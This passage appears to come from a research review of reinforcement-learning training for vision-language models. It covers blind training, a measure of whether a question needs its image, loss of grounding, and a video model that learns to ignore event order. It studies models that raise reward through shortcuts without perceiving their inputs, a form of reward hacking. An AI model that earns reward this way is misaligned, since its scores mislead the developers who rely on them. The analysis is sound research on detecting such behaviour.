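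The blind model learned from the text that remained. In similar experiments on mathematics, Xiang and colleagues deleted part of the training text as well as the images. Qwen3-VL-4B's best blind gain on MathVerse was 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted and almost zero with all of it deleted. A single problem may be unsolvable without its image, but thousands of such problems share formulas, typical answers and solution patterns, so choosing questions that each need an image is not enough to prevent blind gains. However, normal training clearly beat blind training for Qwen3-VL-4B on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench.

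*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports a more extreme result from removing images at test time. Models trained on ViRL39K, a large collection of visual reasoning questions, averaged 56.3% without images and 55.8% with them. On MathVista, replacing the images with blank ones raised accuracy from 61.9% to 65.4%. This is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues, who found that removing the images lowered an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVista from 68.2% to 36.6%.

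Supervised training without images can also be useful as a first stage. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), it raised scores after the usual training with images. The paper suggests that the model learns to follow instructions first, so later training can focus on the images. It still advises against making this standard practice, because a model should report that an image is missing instead of inventing its contents.

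### Losing the ability to find a target

Real images in the training data don't guarantee that a model keeps the visual skills it had. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model twice for 400 steps on Geometry3K with real images. At intervals, they tested it on 600 pairs of coordinate plots in which the question names a point:

| Step | Geometry3K accuracy, runs 1 and 2 | Pairs answered correctly, runs 1 and 2 |
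|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5%, 17.5% | 45.5%, 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1%, 42.8% | 47.7%, 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3%, 49.6% | 45.0%, 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6%, 45.3% | 40.7%, 41.3% |

By the end of training, benchmark accuracy had risen far above its starting point, but the model had become worse at finding a named point. Ye and colleagues call this loss "grounding corrosion". A stable benchmark score can also hide changes on individual questions. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 benchmark answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, yet the number of correct answers changed by only three.

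The cause is uncertain because these runs trained the image encoder, which the 100-step runs had kept fixed, and also used different data filtering and a different reward. The practical risk may be limited, because benchmark accuracy peaked at step 200, when the loss of grounding was still within the margin of error. A developer who stopped there would have avoided most of the damage, but the model would have done no better on this test even though its benchmark score had nearly tripled.

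The mistakes were also consistent. In a separate comparison, three models trained on grey canvases each got 45 to 51 pairs wrong that the untrained model had answered correctly, and 39 of these pairs were the same for all three. Those 39 pairs included 40 questions that all three models got wrong, and the models gave the same wrong answer to 39 of them. The most common error was answering 1 when the right answer was −1. Models trained on real images often gave the same wrong answers, so the missing images were not the cause. Majority voting would have reinforced such errors.

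### Measuring whether a question needs its image

Ye and colleagues argue that a training task should meet two conditions. The image must be necessary for a right answer, and the model must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, since GRPO learns from the difference. To measure both, they had the untrained 7B model answer each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. The visual necessity of question i is

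$$\Delta q_i=b_i-q_{\text{blind},i}$$

where b<sub>i</sub> is the share of right answers with the image and q<sub>blind,i</sub> is the share without it. If the model is right 10 times out of 16 with the image and 6 times without it, the visual necessity is 0.25. The question is learnable if b<sub>i</sub> is above 0 and below 1. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) uses a related measure, how much the image lowers the model's loss, to select data for supervised training.

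Comparing accuracy on a whole benchmark with and without images requires correcting for guessing. Without images, the untrained 3B model scored 40.9% on BLINK, barely above the 37.7% expected from guessing. It scored 39.4% on MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, well above the expected 26.0%. After subtracting the guessing rate from the scores with and without images, the model kept 27% of its accuracy on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse. Without this correction, the figures are 83% and 85%, which makes the two benchmarks look about equally easy to answer without images.

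### Scenes that make the model search

Ye and colleagues built a training set from paired coordinate plots to test their two conditions. In one example, the lowest point, K8, moves sideways between the two plots, which changes the right answer. The model has to give the lowest point's x-coordinate, but the question doesn't name K8, so the model has to find the point before reading the value.

Other pairs change which point is lowest, or change the plot without affecting the answer. This teaches the model to respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. A second type of question asks only for the label of the point, such as K8. Using two plots from each of 720 scenes and asking both questions about each plot gave 2,880 training prompts. Without the image, the untrained 7B model answered correctly in 0.3% of attempts, and 93% of the prompts met both conditions.

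Training used ordinary GRPO, with half the reward for a right answer and half for the format. The training plots had 8 or 12 points, while the main test used new plots with 20. The test also included easier questions that named the target or marked it with an arrow, neither of which appeared in training. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy with real test images:

| How the question identifies the target | Before | Grey canvases, 30 steps | Real images, 30 steps | Real images, 100 steps |
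|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a relation, such as "smallest y-coordinate" | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| By name | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| By name and an arrow | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |

Across four repetitions, the model trained on real images beat the blind-trained one by 33.5 to 38.0 points on the first kind of question. When Ye and colleagues replaced the test images with grey canvases, its accuracy fell to zero.

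Because the image encoder and connector stayed fixed, the information needed to find the right point must already have been in the image vectors, and training with this reward taught the language model to use it. The reward passed 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, but accuracy on new 12- and 20-point plots kept rising through step 75, so the reward was a poor guide to when the model had finished learning.

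### The same reward with a caption in the prompt

A model that sees only grey canvases almost never answers correctly, so at the start of training at least 95% of the blind control's groups contained only wrong answers. The control could therefore learn almost nothing from a reward for right answers. It confirms that the task requires images, but it doesn't show what happens when a model can earn the same reward in another way.

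Ye and colleagues tested this by keeping the images and adding a caption to each training prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the captions without access to the questions. Given only the caption, the untrained 7B model correctly answered 58% of the questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% of those about 12-point plots.

When trained with captions, the model earned nearly all the available reward by step 30, as it had without them. But its accuracy on 20-point plots without captions rose by only 12.0 percentage points, compared with 32.3 after the same training without captions. Supplying captions at test time raised its accuracy to between 61.0% and 65.5%, below the 73% to 76% that the other models reached from the images alone. The reward and the images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the captions, which made it less necessary to look at the images.

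### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Training only on coordinate plots damaged other skills. Ye and colleagues therefore mixed the plots with ordinary questions from ViRL39K, keeping the total amount of training the same. The first column shows results on the development set of 20-point plots, where the untrained model scored 47.0%.

| Share of constructed questions | Finding the target, 20 points | Held-out ViRL39K questions | MathVista | BLINK |
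|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.0% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% | – | – |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% | – | – |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

Training on ordinary questions alone did not improve target finding. Replacing a third of them with constructed questions produced more than 80% of the gain from the full constructed set and kept accuracy on the other tests at or slightly above its starting level. But it lost about three of the four points that training on ordinary questions alone had added on ViRL39K. Each mixture had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

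Training on the constructed set reduced ordinary accuracy mainly on multiple-choice questions, where it fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. The constructed questions had no answer options, so training on them may have made the model less likely to respond by choosing one.

### What the coordinate plots leave open

The new skill transferred to plots that Ye and colleagues had built before the training set, where pair accuracy on questions with a named point rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. It transferred much less to other visual formats. Accuracy on marked plots and tables changed by at most 5.3 points. Not every constructed dataset works. When Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on a different set of 3,000 pairs, it improved at reading marked values but not at finding named points.

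Coordinate plots are also unusually easy to control, because the program that draws them has the coordinates of every point and can change one fact at a time. In a photograph, the background may reveal the answer, and editing one object may leave visible traces. The approach has not been tested on photographs, and Ye and colleagues did not compare it with a perception reward on the same questions.

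### How a video model stops using the order of events

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* follows the growth of a shortcut during training and tries to reverse it with a penalty. The experiments train Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos. The test has 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, and the model answers each one twice, once with the frames in order and once with the frames shuffled. If its answer stays the same, the test counts this as a sign that it ignored the order. The reward is

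$$r=0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda h$$

where a is 1 for a right answer, f is 1 for the right format, and h is 1 if the answer is right and also stays the same after shuffling. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, 75–78% of answers stayed the same during the first 16 steps. The share then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps, and a second run followed almost the same curve. The penalty lowered both this share and accuracy:

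| Penalty strength λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

With λ = 1, the share rose to 89% before falling to 67%, so the shortcut formed and then partly reversed. Starting the penalty earlier also seemed to help. Fifty steps with the penalty lowered the share to 60% when they began before the sudden rise, but left it between 78% and 88% when they began after the shortcut was established. Part of this difference comes from the higher starting share. The longer run also shows that an established shortcut can weaken with more training, so the evidence favours early intervention but doesn't show that late intervention fails.

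The paper interprets the lost accuracy as the part that the shortcut had inflated, but the reward could also explain the loss. With λ = 1, a right answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled receives 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format receives 0.1. The model therefore gets more reward for a wrong answer than for a right one it could have found from a single frame. It could also avoid the penalty by changing its answer whenever the frames look out of order, without understanding the events any better. The results cover one model and one kind of penalty, and shuffling tests only the use of order, since every frame remains visible.

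### What this means for perception rewards

The training questions cause part of the problem that perception rewards are meant to correct. With a plain outcome reward, Ye and colleagues' model learned to find points once the training questions required it. Adding such questions requires no judge or second model, so developers can try it before they build a perception reward.

Even when a question requires the image, the outcome reward may not train the model to read it accurately. The answer to the K8 question is a number that the model reads directly from the plot, so a right answer is strong evidence of a right reading. In that case, the outcome reward works much like the IoU reward for boxes. The graph puzzles of Wu and colleagues also require the image, but the model has to solve the puzzle after copying the graph, and it still misread most of the graphs after training with the outcome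 reward. The outcome reward is a weaker measure of perception when the answer takes more reasoning after the reading, so a separate perception reward can add more.

Blind training can also test perception rewards. In Perception-R1, for instance, some of the listed visual facts only repeat the question, so a policy trained without images could earn part of the visual reward, and running this control would show how much. It would also help explain why the puzzles in *SSL4RL* improved answers about social relations so much. The language shortcut rate can't replace this control, because it tests whether a trained model's descriptions are sufficient, not whether the model learned to write them from images.
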